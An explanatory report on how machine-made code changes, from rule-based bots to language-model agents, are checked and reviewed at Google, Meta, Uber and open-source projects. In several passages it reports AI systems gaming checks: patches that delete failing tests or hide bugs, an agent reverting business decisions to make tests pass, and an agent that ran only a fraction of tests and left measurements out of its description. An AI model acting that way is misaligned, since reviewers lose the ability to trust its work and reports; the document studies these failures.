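There is little evidence that limits reduce reviewing work. DataFusion's clearest gain, a shorter wait for tests, came from moving the tests, not from limiting requests. In Raskin and colleagues' data, maintainers flagged 342 of the requests opened in May 2026, 327 in June and 335 in July, so the number did not visibly drop after GitHub introduced its cap in mid-June. But few projects may have turned the cap on by then, and maintainers may have become more willing to use the label. Hora and colleagues consider it an open question whether such measures work without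 discouraging legitimate contributors.

### Objections

These limits probably hurt newcomers most. Lamb admits that his priorities create a "chicken-and-egg problem", because people need a track record to get reviewed but can't build one without reviews. He replies that motivated contributors will find a way, and that AI tools now teach programming better than overworked maintainers can. The first reply is only a hope. The second may be right about programming in general, but a project also needs people who learn its code well enough to replace the maintainers who leave.

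Some limits are much easier on newcomers than others. A limit of three open pull requests is plenty for someone who writes each one carefully, while a minimum account age excludes beginners however careful they are. One policy forbids using AI on issues that are marked as easy and come with instructions, presumably to save them for people who are learning.

Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because a maintainer often can't tell whether an agent wrote the code. Submitters disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9 percent of the flagged requests, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure compliance, because some of the projects may not have required disclosure and the sample leaves out good requests whose submitters were open about using AI. They still suggest that people who send poor requests seldom volunteer the information. The digital rights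 group EFF decided against a complete ban on AI in its own projects, partly because it thought a ban would be impractical to enforce.

Deno encourages contributors to disclose AI use by not penalising it, but rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect that the author has hidden it. That works only if their suspicions are usually right. For 117 of the flagged requests, the only reason maintainers gave was that the request looked AI-generated, and for 439 they gave no reason. Only 4.1 percent of authors protested, which Raskin and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But the median request was closed within six hours, and a beginner whose first request is closed that quickly may leave without protesting.

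Requiring people to understand their changes seems easier to check, because a reviewer can ask them a question. But in Lamb's experience, an agent can answer within minutes, leaving the reviewer to judge whether the person learned anything.

Projects may also refuse useful fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests to his terminal library involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw were often wrong or covered up deeper bugs, but most from the past year have been "in the right ballpark". Many bugs used to wait until he had a free evening, but now the people who report them can often send a fix.

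In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers merged 11 of the flagged requests and marked 12 others as superseded by requests that included some of their changes. Few flagged requests proved useful, but maintainers closed most of them too quickly to find out how many of the rest would have worked.

Maintainers with their own agents can reply that they need the bug report more than the code. Suppose the shop's developer finds a bug in PocketBase and her agent fixes it. She can't open a pull request, but she can describe the bug and link to her fork. The maintainers can then use her fix or generate their own. If a project also closes its issues to outsiders, contributors need another way to report bugs.

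## Automated change and fix systems before language models

Google faced a problem like the open-source maintainers' years before coding agents existed. As its tools for editing code in bulk improved, one engineer could produce thousands of edits with little effort, and colleagues across the company had to review them. Google, Facebook and Uber each built systems that presented machine-made changes to engineers without taking too much of their time. These systems used rules that engineers had written or patterns in past fixes, so reviewers had a good idea of what to expect.

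### A large-scale change at Google

*Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter in *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020), describes how Google makes the same kind of edit throughout its codebase. A large-scale change is a set of related edits too big to submit in one piece. Most of these changes have almost no effect on what the programs do.

Suppose a team at Google maintains a function that pauses a program. Engineers write `sleep_ms(5000)` to wait five seconds, and the team wants them to write `sleep(milliseconds(5000))` so that nobody mistakes the unit. The codebase contains 20,000 calls to the old function. For now, the old function keeps working by passing each call to the new one, so the edits don't all have to happen at once. (The functions and numbers are invented, but Wright describes this process.)

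The team first writes a short proposal that explains the reason for the change, estimates how many pieces it will be split into, and answers questions that reviewers might ask. About a dozen experienced engineers discuss it by email. They rarely refuse, and have rejected outright only proposals that were dangerous or hardly worth the effort, such as converting British spelling to American. One of their most common requests is to send every piece to a single expert instead of to the owners of each project.

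Next, the team writes a program that makes the edits. An index of Google's code lists every call to `sleep_ms`, and the program rewrites each call using the code's syntax tree, which represents its structure. A formatter then adjusts the layout so that the result looks like code a person wrote. Google's rule of thumb is that writing a program takes less effort than editing by hand once a change needs more than 500 edits. The team can run the program again if somebody adds a new call.

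A tool called Rosie splits the 20,000 edits into small changes called shards, along project and ownership boundaries. Each shard has to work by itself, so a delayed shard doesn't hold up the others as it could in a stack of pull requests. Rosie also limits how many shards of one change can be open at a time.

Google's CI system then runs every test that depends on a shard's files, even indirectly. For most shards, that is fewer than a thousand tests out of millions. Some tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes fail even when the code is fine. Google's engineers have come to trust these machine-made edits more than flaky tests, so Rosie ignores any test that has recently been flaky.

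Rosie looks for a reviewer only after the tests have run. Files throughout the codebase list the owners who may approve changes to each part of it. Rosie picks a suitable owner and adds others if the first doesn't respond. Google expected owners to review shards like any other change, but they often gave the shards only a cursory look. In Wright's view, they trusted the engineers behind the changes too much.

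Google therefore now sends owners only the shards that need their knowledge of the project. In the example, one such shard might change a project whose tests replace `sleep_ms` with a fake version. The rest go to a global approver, who may approve changes anywhere in the codebase and knows the language or library concerned. Her tools compare each shard with the expected pattern and approve those that match, so she reads only the exceptions, such as shards with merge conflicts. If 2,950 of 3,000 shards contain only the expected replacement, she reads the other 50.

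In Fuchsia, an operating system that Google develops in public, candidates for global approver must have shown that they can make large-scale changes across the whole codebase. They must also notify all the existing approvers and wait at least one business day for discussion and approval.

Wright doesn't give an acceptance rate for shards. A rate would not mean much, because owners can question a large-scale change but not veto it. They can appeal to the committee that approved the proposal, but rarely do. Google merges thousands of such changes a day with this process.

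### Tricorder's limit on false alarms

Once the calls to `sleep_ms` are gone, the team has to stop people from adding new ones. Google uses Tricorder, a platform that runs automatic checks on code under review, to flag any new call.

Tricorder runs many other checks and posts their warnings as comments beside the code. Some include a suggested fix, which the author can look at and apply with a click. Since the author is already working on that code, nobody has to open a separate request for the fix. Readers can also mark a warning as not useful.

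Google requires each check to keep its false alarms below 10 percent. It counts a warning as a false alarm if the developer sees it and takes no action, even if the warning was technically correct. A check therefore has to produce warnings that developers find worth their attention.

### Getafix and SapFix at Facebook

Facebook's Getafix also suggested fixes during review, but it learned them from the past work of the company's engineers. It started from the warnings of Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code. Many of these warnings are about variables that may be null, meaning they refer to no object, and using a null variable can crash the program.

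Bader, Scott and colleagues (2019) describe how Getafix learned from pairs of files, one from before an engineer fixed a warning and one from after. It grouped similar edits and turned each group into a pattern with blanks for the names. One pattern produces this fix in an Android app, where the code runs when a screen closes:

```
 void onDestroyView() {
+    if (mListView == null)
+        return;
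     mListView.clearListeners();
     mListView = null;
 }
```

The two new lines leave the function early if there is no list to clear. Several patterns usually fit the same warning, so Getafix gave each possible fix a score:

score = prevalence × location × specialization

Prevalence is the share of past human fixes that used the pattern. Location is how often people applied the pattern at the same distance from the warning. Specialization is higher for patterns that match fewer places in the code. In the paper's example, a general pattern that inserts an early return anywhere scores 0.03 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.3. A narrower pattern that inserts it just before a call on the same variable scores 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6. The narrower pattern ranks higher, although engineers used it less often, because it fits this code much more closely.

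Getafix then applied the highest-scoring fix and ran Infer again. It showed the developer this one fix, next to the original warning in the review tool, only if the warning disappeared, which happened in 84 percent of cases.

In the first three months, developers dealt with about 250 null warnings that came with a suggested fix, and accepted 106 of the fixes (42 percent). They wrote an equivalent fix themselves in another 9 percent of cases. The acceptance rate was around 60 percent for two other types of warning. Facebook also found that developers fixed 4 and 12 percent more of those two types when they saw a suggestion, or about 80 extra warnings a month in total. This increase is better evidence of a benefit than the acceptance rates, since developers might have fixed many of the same warnings without help.

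Facebook said that engineers found the suggestions intuitive to review because they resembled past fixes. Engineers sometimes silence a null warning by adding an assertion that the variable can't be null, and Bader and colleagues left these fixes out of the suggestions to avoid encouraging the habit.

SapFix proposed fixes for crashes that Sapienz, an automated testing tool, had found in Facebook's Android apps. Getafix was one of its methods for generating them. An engineer decided whether to use each fix. Facebook reported that reviewers had accepted some of them and that the company had put them into production, but its announcement gives no acceptance rate. The often quoted figure of about three quarters refers to Sapienz's bug reports, which developers mostly fixed themselves.

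### Piranha at Uber

Uber's Piranha only deleted code. Its targets were old feature flags, switches that let a company turn part of an app on or off for some users without releasing a new version. If the shop tried Saturday deliveries in one city first, its code might check a flag to decide which days to offer. Once every customer has Saturday deliveries, the check is useless. Piranha worked on Java, Swift and Objective-C, but in the shop's Python its change would look like this:

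```
 def delivery_days():
-    if flags.enabled("saturday_delivery"):
-        return MONDAY_TO_SATURDAY
-    else:
-        return MONDAY_TO_FRIDAY
+    return MONDAY_TO_SATURDAY
```

*Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a system that queried Uber's flag database every week for feature flags that looked obsolete, for example because nobody had changed their settings for eight weeks. For each flag, it replaced the code that checked the flag with the flag's known value, then removed code that could no longer run and tests of the old behaviour. This took less than three minutes. By default, the diff went to the person who had created the flag, and a bot sent a reminder if they didn't respond.

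The flag's author was important to the review because the diff doesn't show whether a flag is obsolete. Uber deliberately keeps some flags so that it can turn off a faulty feature without updating the app. The author could accept the change, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still in use. However, some authors had changed teams or left the company, and Barik and colleagues list ownership among the system's main difficulties.

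Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha produced diffs for 1,381 flags, about 17 percent of Uber's total. Developers merged 65 percent of the diffs without changes. They dealt with over 88 percent in some way, and with three quarters within a week.

InfoQ (2020) reports that developers processed almost 95 percent of the Objective-C diffs but around 55 percent of the Java ones. Over 99 percent of the Objective-C diffs passed CI, compared with 71 percent for Java, so people may well have put off the Java diffs because those diffs needed more work. But engineers on the iPhone app, which used Objective-C and Swift, also had another reason to delete code, because Apple's App Store had stricter limits on app size.

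### Repairnator

These companies tested their systems on their own engineers, while researchers in Sweden and France tested a similar bot, Repairnator, on developers they didn't know. Repairnator watched open-source Java projects for failing tests, reproduced the failures and searched for small edits that made the tests pass. A member of the team checked each patch before proposing it to the project as a pull request.

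Repairnator's first long run, in 2017, covered 11,523 failing builds. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) report in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* that the bot reproduced 3,551 of the failures and found 15 patches, none of them good enough because they came after the developers' own fixes or made the tests pass only by coincidence.

The second run, in the first half of 2018, went a little better. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports 6,173 failures and 102 patches. A researcher discarded almost nine in ten of the patches, the team proposed the remaining 12, and developers merged five. The resulting acceptance rate of 42 percent, the same as Getafix's for null warnings, covers only the patches that passed the researcher's screening.

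Repairnator's first success took less than two hours from build to merge. The build started at 12:28 on 12 January 2018 and failed two minutes later. Repairnator detected the failure at 13:08 and produced a patch by 13:18. A researcher checked the patch at 13:35, and the developer merged it at 14:10. He wrote that he thought he had already fixed the problem.

He also thought that a person had sent the patch. The researchers submitted Repairnator's patches under the name Luc Esape, with a profile picture and an invented job in their lab, because earlier research had found that people accept identical contributions less readily from bots. They revealed afterwards that Esape was a bot. This removed one source of bias, but it means the five merges don't show how maintainers would have treated an openly automated request.

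Some of the seven unmerged patches got no answer. For others, the maintainers asked for more changes, which Repairnator couldn't make. Today's coding agents can usually respond to such requests, but the reviewer then has another version to read.

### Dependency-update bots

Before coding agents, by far the most common machine-made pull requests came from bots that update dependencies, the outside libraries a project uses. If the shop creates its invoices with a PDF library, a bot detects when version 2.3.2 comes out and opens a pull request to replace 2.3.1. The diff may be a single line. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, opened over 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

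*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin of an earlier bot, Greenkeeper. The study found that projects with Greenkeeper updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often but merged only 32 percent of its pull requests. If an update broke something, developers became suspicious of later ones. Each request was small, but new releases kept prompting more, and some developers ignored them all when too many arrived.

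Dependabot did better in the projects that He and his coauthors examined, where developers merged 70 percent of its 502,752 ordinary updates, with a median wait of about four hours. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer study included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot requests, which excludes any that ignored it from the start. Dependabot itself had closed nine of ten unmerged requests that the researchers looked at closely, because a newer version had come out or somebody had updated the library by hand, so an unmerged request often wasn't a rejection.

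Of the 131 developers surveyed, about three quarters agreed that Dependabot's pull requests took little work to review and merge. Many merged a request if the tests passed and otherwise did the update themselves. But 31 percent said Dependabot often opened more requests than they could handle, and 11.3 percent of the projects had switched from it to an alternative. Dependabot can also show how often other projects' tests passed after the same update. This would help reviewers whose own tests are poor, but the scores were too rarely available to be much use.

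Approving updates quickly, or merging them automatically as some projects do, is risky because reviewers can't tell from a new version number what the code does. In March 2026, attackers used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, that installed software giving them remote access. A pull request to adopt one of these versions would have looked like any other update, and the project's tests would probably have passed.

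Dependabot now has a setting that makes it wait before proposing a new release, so that others have time to discover an attack. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted the setting by the end of April 2026. Most chose a seven-day delay. For dependency updates, waiting a week may protect a project more than reviewing the diff carefully.

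### What made these changes cheap to review

Four conditions helped reviewers. Google's large-scale changes and Getafix met all of them, while the other systems met some only in part:

| System | One kind of edit at a time | Known pattern | Checks passed before review | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's large-scale changes | Yes | Yes | All affected tests, except flaky ones | Project owners or a global approver |
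| Getafix | Yes | Yes, from past fixes | The warning had disappeared | The developer who got the warning |
| Piranha | Yes | Yes | In most cases | The flag's author, if still there |
| Repairnator | Partly | Partly | The failing tests now passed | No |
| Dependabot | Yes | Yes | If the project has good tests | Depends on the project |
| An open-ended agent task | No | No | Sometimes | Usually whoever started the agent |

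A known pattern helps most when there are many changes. The global approver has to understand the `sleep_ms` replacement only once, and a program can then check thousands of shards against it. If the shop's agent opens ten pull requests for ten different bugs, the reviewer has to understand ten problems. Even when an agent reports that it only renamed a function, someone has to check that it changed nothing else.

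Passing tests are also stronger evidence for some changes than for others. The `sleep_ms` replacement should leave every program's behaviour unchanged, so existing tests are a good check. They can't show whether a new feature does what customers need, and an agent may have written the tests for that feature. A program that keeps trying edits until the tests pass may also find one that passes without fixing the bug, as Repairnator's early patches illustrate. Coding agents carry the same risk because they too revise their work until it passes.

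The engineers behind a large-scale change know the library and the edit well enough to answer questions and repair mistakes. An agent's pull request usually has an owner in the sense that somebody started the agent, but a developer who gave it a one-sentence task may know little more about the result than the reviewer does.

An agent could meet more of these conditions if it had a narrower task, such as writing the program that replaces the 20,000 calls instead of editing them itself. An expert could review that program and the pattern it follows, and Google's process could handle the shards as before. This wouldn't work for the free-shipping bug, which needs only one edit, and the reviewer would still have to find out what the shop promised its customers.

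## Company systems that write changes with language models

Starting in 2023, Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) used language models for some tasks they had previously handled with rules and past fixes. A model can attempt a repair that fits no known pattern, but its changes are less predictable, so the companies ran several checks on each change before showing it to an engineer.

An engineer still had to approve the result. At Google, a change merges once its author and all its reviewers are satisfied and no automated check blocks it, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024). Engineers at Meta cannot skip review either, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025).

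### Checks before review

Meta's TestGen-LLM adds tests to those that engineers have already written. According to *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024), the tool discards a new test if it doesn't build, fails any of five runs, or covers no line of code that the existing tests miss. In the last two months of 2023, the models made 32,531 attempts, and 1,321 (4 percent) passed all three filters.

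The second filter can discard tests that found a bug, because the tool can't distinguish a bug from a mistake in the test. Suppose it had worked on the shop's shipping code before the fix. It would have discarded a test that expected free shipping at exactly 50 euros, because that test would have failed. A test that expected a charge of 4.95 euros would have passed. If that test also covered a new line, the tool would have proposed it, and a reviewer who didn't know about the shop's promise might have approved a test that passes only while the bug remains.

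Google used a language model to repair bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a program as it runs and report faults such as reading a variable before anything has set it. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes a system in which a small model picked the file most likely to need a change and a version of Gemini, Google's language model, rewrote it. Software then reran the tests and the sanitizer. The system fixed 15 percent of the bugs. The team read the patches before the code's owners saw them and rejected 10 to 20 percent because they either didn't fix the bug or made the code worse.

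When a test fails in merged code at Meta, a rule-based bot looks for the change that broke it and assigns the problem to an engineer. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts work on the same problem in the background, repeatedly editing the code and running tests until it is done or reaches a limit. In its first trial, on 123 failures that engineers had already fixed, the agent repaired 42.3 percent when it got feedback from tests and code analysis tools after its edits, and 28.5 percent without that feedback.

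In production, a patch had to make the broken test pass, satisfy a second language model that judged its quality, and pass CI. It then went to the team that owned the test, with the test results and a record of the agent's steps.

The percentages in the paper imply that the judge misclassified 126 of the 244 patches that engineers had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. According to the paper's text, most of these were bad patches that the judge accepted, but according to its table, most were good patches that the judge rejected. Rejecting good patches wastes the agent's work but not the reviewers' time.

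### One output, several acceptance rates

With so many steps between the model and the codebase, an acceptance rate means little until one knows where the counting starts. Suppose the shop's agent writes 120 changes over a few months:

| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote | 120 |
| Passed the automatic checks and went to reviewers | 100 |
| Reviewers made a decision on | 50 |
| The team merged | 40 |
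| Merged without edits | 30 |

The shop's developers merged 40 of the 50 agent changes they reviewed, so it can truthfully report an acceptance rate of 80 percent. It can also truthfully report 40 percent, if it counts all the changes that reached reviewers, or 33 percent, if it counts everything the agent wrote. The last figure falls to 25 percent if only changes merged without edits count as accepted.

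Two of Meta's systems come with enough counts to calculate more than one rate:

| System | Submitted | Reviewed | Accepted | Share of submitted | Share of reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 94% | 94% |
| TestGen-LLM, Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 40 | 36 | 86% | 90% |
| TestGen-LLM, Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 208 | 144 | 51% | 69% |
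| TestGen-LLM, all three | 339 | 265 | 196 | 58% | 74% |
| Test repair agent, February to April 2025 | 1,589 | 1,285 | 405 | 25% | 32% |

The headline figure for TestGen-LLM is that engineers accepted 73 percent of its recommendations. That is close to the share of reviewed tests and well above the 58 percent of submitted ones. (Meta withdrew 13 of the tests itself, so they count as submitted but not as reviewed.)

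The Facebook row is probably the best guide to how engineers react to such tests in ordinary work, because the tool submitted its tests directly and nobody had prepared the reviewers. In the December trial on Instagram, two of the paper's authors looked at the tests before passing them on, and engineers knew that some might be coming.

About a fifth of the changes on Facebook and from the repair agent were never reviewed. Maddila and colleagues suggest that engineers might have merged more of the agent's fixes with enough reviewers. That is possible, but engineers may also have ignored the fixes that looked least promising.

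The table also gives a rough idea of how much reviewing each system requires. Engineers reviewed about four of TestGen-LLM's tests for every three they accepted, but more than three of the repair agent's fixes for every one they merged. For the repair agent to save time overall, each merged fix therefore has to save more time than it takes to review three fixes, although a quick rejection may take only a minute.

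Google's sanitizer patches have the highest acceptance rate of all, because code owners approved about 95 percent of those they received. Suppose the sanitizers find 1,000 bugs and the model produces 150 patches that pass the tests. The team rejects between 15 and 30 of these, and the owners accept between 114 and 128 of the rest. The owners have then accepted 95 percent of the patches they saw, roughly four fifths of those that passed the tests, and about 12 percent of what it would take to fix every bug. (This assumes that the 15 percent describes patches before the team's own screening. If it describes them afterwards, the last figure is about 14 percent.)

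Another Google system, from 2023, suggests edits in response to reviewers' comments. If a reviewer asks for a variable to be renamed, for example, the code's author gets a finished edit to apply. Code authors used the suggestions to address 7.5 percent of all reviewer comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, which describes a similar system at Meta, gives Google's rate as 15 percent, counting only comments for which the model had enough confidence in its edit. If both figures cover the same period, the model was confident about roughly half of the comments. Meta's rate was 19 percent, but its researchers don't claim that this makes their system better than Google's.

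Applying an edit may not resolve the reviewer's concern. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* distinguishes between applying an edit, closing the discussion and repairing the fault. A pull request's author could do the first two without repairing the fault.

Sometimes a company reports how many changes its system contributed but not how many it attempted, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, and reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months.

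Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its service that looks for crashes in open-source software by feeding programs unusual inputs. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. During the trial phase, Google's engineers also read every proposed patch before the maintainers receive it, and Google sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code. This screening spares maintainers some reviewing, but it would also raise any acceptance rate that counted only the patches they saw. Google calls its engineers' review temporary, so a later rate might not be comparable with one from the trial.

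### Why engineers rejected changes

The most instructive rejections are of changes that passed every automatic check. Two of the five tests that engineers turned down on Instagram contained no assertion, the line that compares a result with the expected one. In the shop's code, such a test might look like this:

```
def test_shipping_cost():
    shipping_cost(small_order)
    # TODO: check the result
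```

The test builds, passes every time and covers new lines, so it gets through all three filters, but it would still pass if the shipping cost were far too high. Engineers rejected two more tests because each checked several things at once, and another because the method it tested was too trivial to need a test.

Some of Google's sanitizer patches had the same weakness. One kind removed the failing test instead of fixing the code. Another patch dealt with a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and can corrupt it. The patch made the parts run one after the other and added a comment that they could not run in parallel because of the race. This stops the error but loses the speed that running them in parallel was meant to provide. Nowakowski and Keller also warn that models learn to suggest temporary fixes if their training data includes changes that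 engineers meant to revisit.

For the test repair agent, Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 comments from engineers by subject:

| What the comment was about | Comments |
|---|---|
| The test was already fixed, or was unreliable | 47 |
| The fix was partly right and still useful | 19 |
| The agent did not understand the production system | 11 |
| Approval, thanks or surprise | 8 |
| The reviewer did not know the code | 6 |
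| The agent changed the code when the test was wrong, or the reverse | 6 |
| The change failed a check that the agent had not run | 3 |

Nearly half of the comments therefore concerned failures that needed no repair or that an engineer had already written a fix for. In the second case, the agent's fix may still have been good. Duplicates are also a common reason for rejecting agents' pull requests on GitHub, but a company can do more to prevent them. Meta added a test run before the agent starts, to confirm that the test fails reliably, and a rule that withholds the agent's fix if an engineer has already attached one to the task.

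Deciding whether the code or the test is wrong is harder to automate. Suppose the shop lowers its limit for free shipping from 50 euros to 40, and an old test still expects a customer with a 45-euro basket to pay for shipping. The test fails. An agent can make it pass by putting the limit back to 50, which undoes a business decision, or by updating the test. Engineers often complained that Meta's agent had reversed the change that broke the test. Meta then added a check that fails a patch if it closely resembles such a reversal, and experimented with letting the agent edit test files. The risk of allowing such edits is that the agent can also weaken tests until they pass.

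The agent also lacked information that was not in the failing test. One of its changes would have removed a feature flag that a running program still used. Uber engineers who reviewed Piranha's changes had to watch for the same mistake.

Reviewers also lacked knowledge. One wrote, "I have no context on this so probably can't review it", and asked a colleague to find someone suitable. Some changes in the queue never got a review. Meta responded by making the titles and descriptions clearer and by working with other teams to create incentives for reviewing AI-generated code. These incentives should increase the number of reviews, but they don't give reviewers the missing context.

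The 19 comments about partly correct fixes describe two kinds of cases that the acceptance rate obscures. Some engineers used a fix to find the faulty file and then wrote their own solution, so the fix saved them work even though it counted as a failure. Others merged a fix they considered less than ideal because it improved on the existing code, and it counted as a success.

Code owners at Google accepted the sanitizer patches without discussion more often than they do changes from colleagues. Nowakowski and Keller think this may be because the team had already removed the bad patches, but they also raise the possibility that owners trusted the patches more because a machine had produced them. The concern about trust is reasonable, because Google had seen owners give its large-scale changes only a cursory look. Google could test it by sending owners some of the patches the team had rejected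 and counting how many they approve.

### Narrow and open-ended tasks

One would expect engineers to accept more changes when the task is narrow, and TestGen-LLM and the sanitizer patches fit that expectation. The edits for review comments don't. Renaming a variable is about as narrow as a task can be, yet authors at Google applied only 15 percent of the edits that the model was confident in. Ignoring a suggestion costs nothing, and an author may find it quicker to make a small edit than to check somebody else's. (For the same reason, it means little that the test repair agent's 25.5 percent is above the 21 and 22 percent that earlier papers reported for autocomplete suggestions. Developers reject those by typing on.)

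It seems to matter more whether an automatic check measures what the reviewer cares about. A new test can't break existing code, and the extra coverage is a large part of what the engineer wants. When a sanitizer stops reporting a bug, that is good evidence that the bug is gone, though someone has to check that the patch didn't just hide it. When the test repair agent gets a test to pass, it may have fixed the code or reversed a decision.

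Code migrations, such as moving thousands of calls to a new library, have a clear goal but touch a lot of code. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report that language models can significantly reduce the time migrations take and make them easier to start and finish (*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*). They call their paper an experience report and did not compare the models with other methods. Google has since said that agents and developers together completed one complex migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier (The Decoder, *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Time saved on a whole migration is arguably a more useful measure than an acceptance rate, because it should include the time spent on bad changes. But Google chose this example, and one migration is weak evidence about others.

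Atlassian, the maker of Jira, tried to catch misunderstandings before any code was written. Its system, HULA, writes a plan that the engineer can correct, then writes the code, which the engineer also reviews. According to *AppLooper* (2026), Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that engineers thought HULA could save them effort on some straightforward tasks but still had concerns about the quality of its code. Reviewing a plan can prevent a wrong approach, but it gives the engineer a second thing to read and can't show whether the resulting code is good.

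*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) describes a more recent test, in which Google's newest model had to make the company's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents, add "no noticeable overhead" to any program built with it. The prompt named no slow function and suggested no fix, but it required the model to keep the public interface unchanged and add a test for each improvement.

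The agent's first attempt took two hours and found real bottlenecks. But it also subtly changed the format of some public data, mishandled special cases in the tests, ran only 216 of the project's nearly 17,000 tests and left the measurements out of the description. The team then added its guidelines for maintainers to the repository and asked for a single pull request that the maintainers would approve, with measurements from before and after the change. The second attempt took 11 hours. The agent read 12 files of guidelines before editing anything. Three minutes before the end, it found a bug in its own work and ran all 16,892 tests again.

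The resulting pull request proposed six optimisations in 32 files. The reviewers accepted two and rejected four. One accepted change stops the kit from copying a whole conversation when a program needs only part of it, and cuts the time to prepare a long session by about 40 percent. The other loads large libraries only when a program uses them, which makes the kit start 21 percent faster.

The team accepted two of the six optimisations, an acceptance rate of one third. The rate per pull request would be 100 percent if the team removed the other four and merged the same request, and zero if it closed the request and copied the accepted two into a new request. The agent could have opened six requests, but it was prompted to open one, so the reviewers had to separate the six ideas themselves. TestGen-LLM, by contrast, submitted each test as its own change, which made each one easy to accept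 or reject.

Human involvement in this work varies, and the available figures measure different things. Google said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that developers reviewed the generated code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved.

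The 75 and 88 percent figures are compatible. If an agent writes every line of a change and a developer redirects it once, the lines count as AI-generated and the change counts as one that needed a human. The other 12 percent of changes may still have been reviewed, since a person can approve a change without having steered the agent.

### What companies choose to publish

Nearly all of these figures come from employees of the companies that built the systems. The article about the Agent Development Kit was published to mark the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, and one of its three authors works in marketing. It discloses the four rejected optimisations and the faults of the first attempt. But it covers only one codebase, which the company selected, and there may have been others where the agent found nothing.

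Meta's paper on test repair reports that most of the agent's fixes never merged, and it gives engineers' complaints at length. The comments came from an internal feedback group that all employees can read, which Meta's researchers expect to attract more criticism than a random sample would. Even so, Meta had by then expanded the system from 10 to 50 percent of its test failures, and then to all of them. Companies have little reason to write papers about agents they switch off early in a trial, so the published acceptance rates are probably higher than those of a typical attempt to build such an agent.

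## Machine review and approval by risk

When companies first let language models write changes, engineers still approved each one. Some companies have since given part of that job to AI systems. In machine review, an AI system reviews a change and comments on it, blocks it or approves it. Under approval by risk, how many people must approve a change, if any, depends on its estimated risk. The two usually go together, because a team that accepts some changes without human approval wants another check on them.

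### Comments, blocks and approvals

Suppose a machine reviewer checks the shop's shipping fix and finds that the basket page has its own copy of the old rule. It can post a comment, which the developer may ignore, or block the merge until she deals with the problem. If it finds nothing, it can approve the fix. If the shop accepts machine approvals, the fix then reaches customers without a colleague seeing it.

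| What the machine does | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed defect |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Somebody reads a useless comment | Low, if a person still reviews the change |
| Blocks | The merge waits until somebody clears the finding | Low, if a person still reviews the change |
| Approves in place of a person | A person reviews a change that didn't need it | The defect reaches customers unless another check catches it |

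A reviewer that raises few false alarms is therefore good enough to comment on changes. To approve them, it also has to miss very few problems, and misses are much harder to measure than false alarms.

Anthropic sells a machine reviewer modelled on one that it runs on nearly all its own pull requests, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, says that it comments on pull requests and labels findings by severity, but does not approve or block requests. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that teams using AI in review set a GitHub rule requiring a code owner's approval. The company's Claude Code team gives machines more power than this over its own code.

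### The Claude Code team's process

Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without more reverts or incidents. To track this, it counts human approvals and comments and measures how long pull requests wait for a person. Wang also counts the time people spend fixing problems caused by bad code, so skipping a review saves no time if fixing the resulting problems takes as long as the review would have.

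As of October 2026, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter before anyone opens a pull request. A second agent then reviews the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code.

Once the request is open, CI tests it on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding to remove false alarms, and the remaining findings are ranked by severity. The vote can't catch bugs that the first agents all missed. A separate security review also runs, and open findings from either review block the merge. For some projects, security checks start earlier, when Anthropic has Claude compare design documents with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

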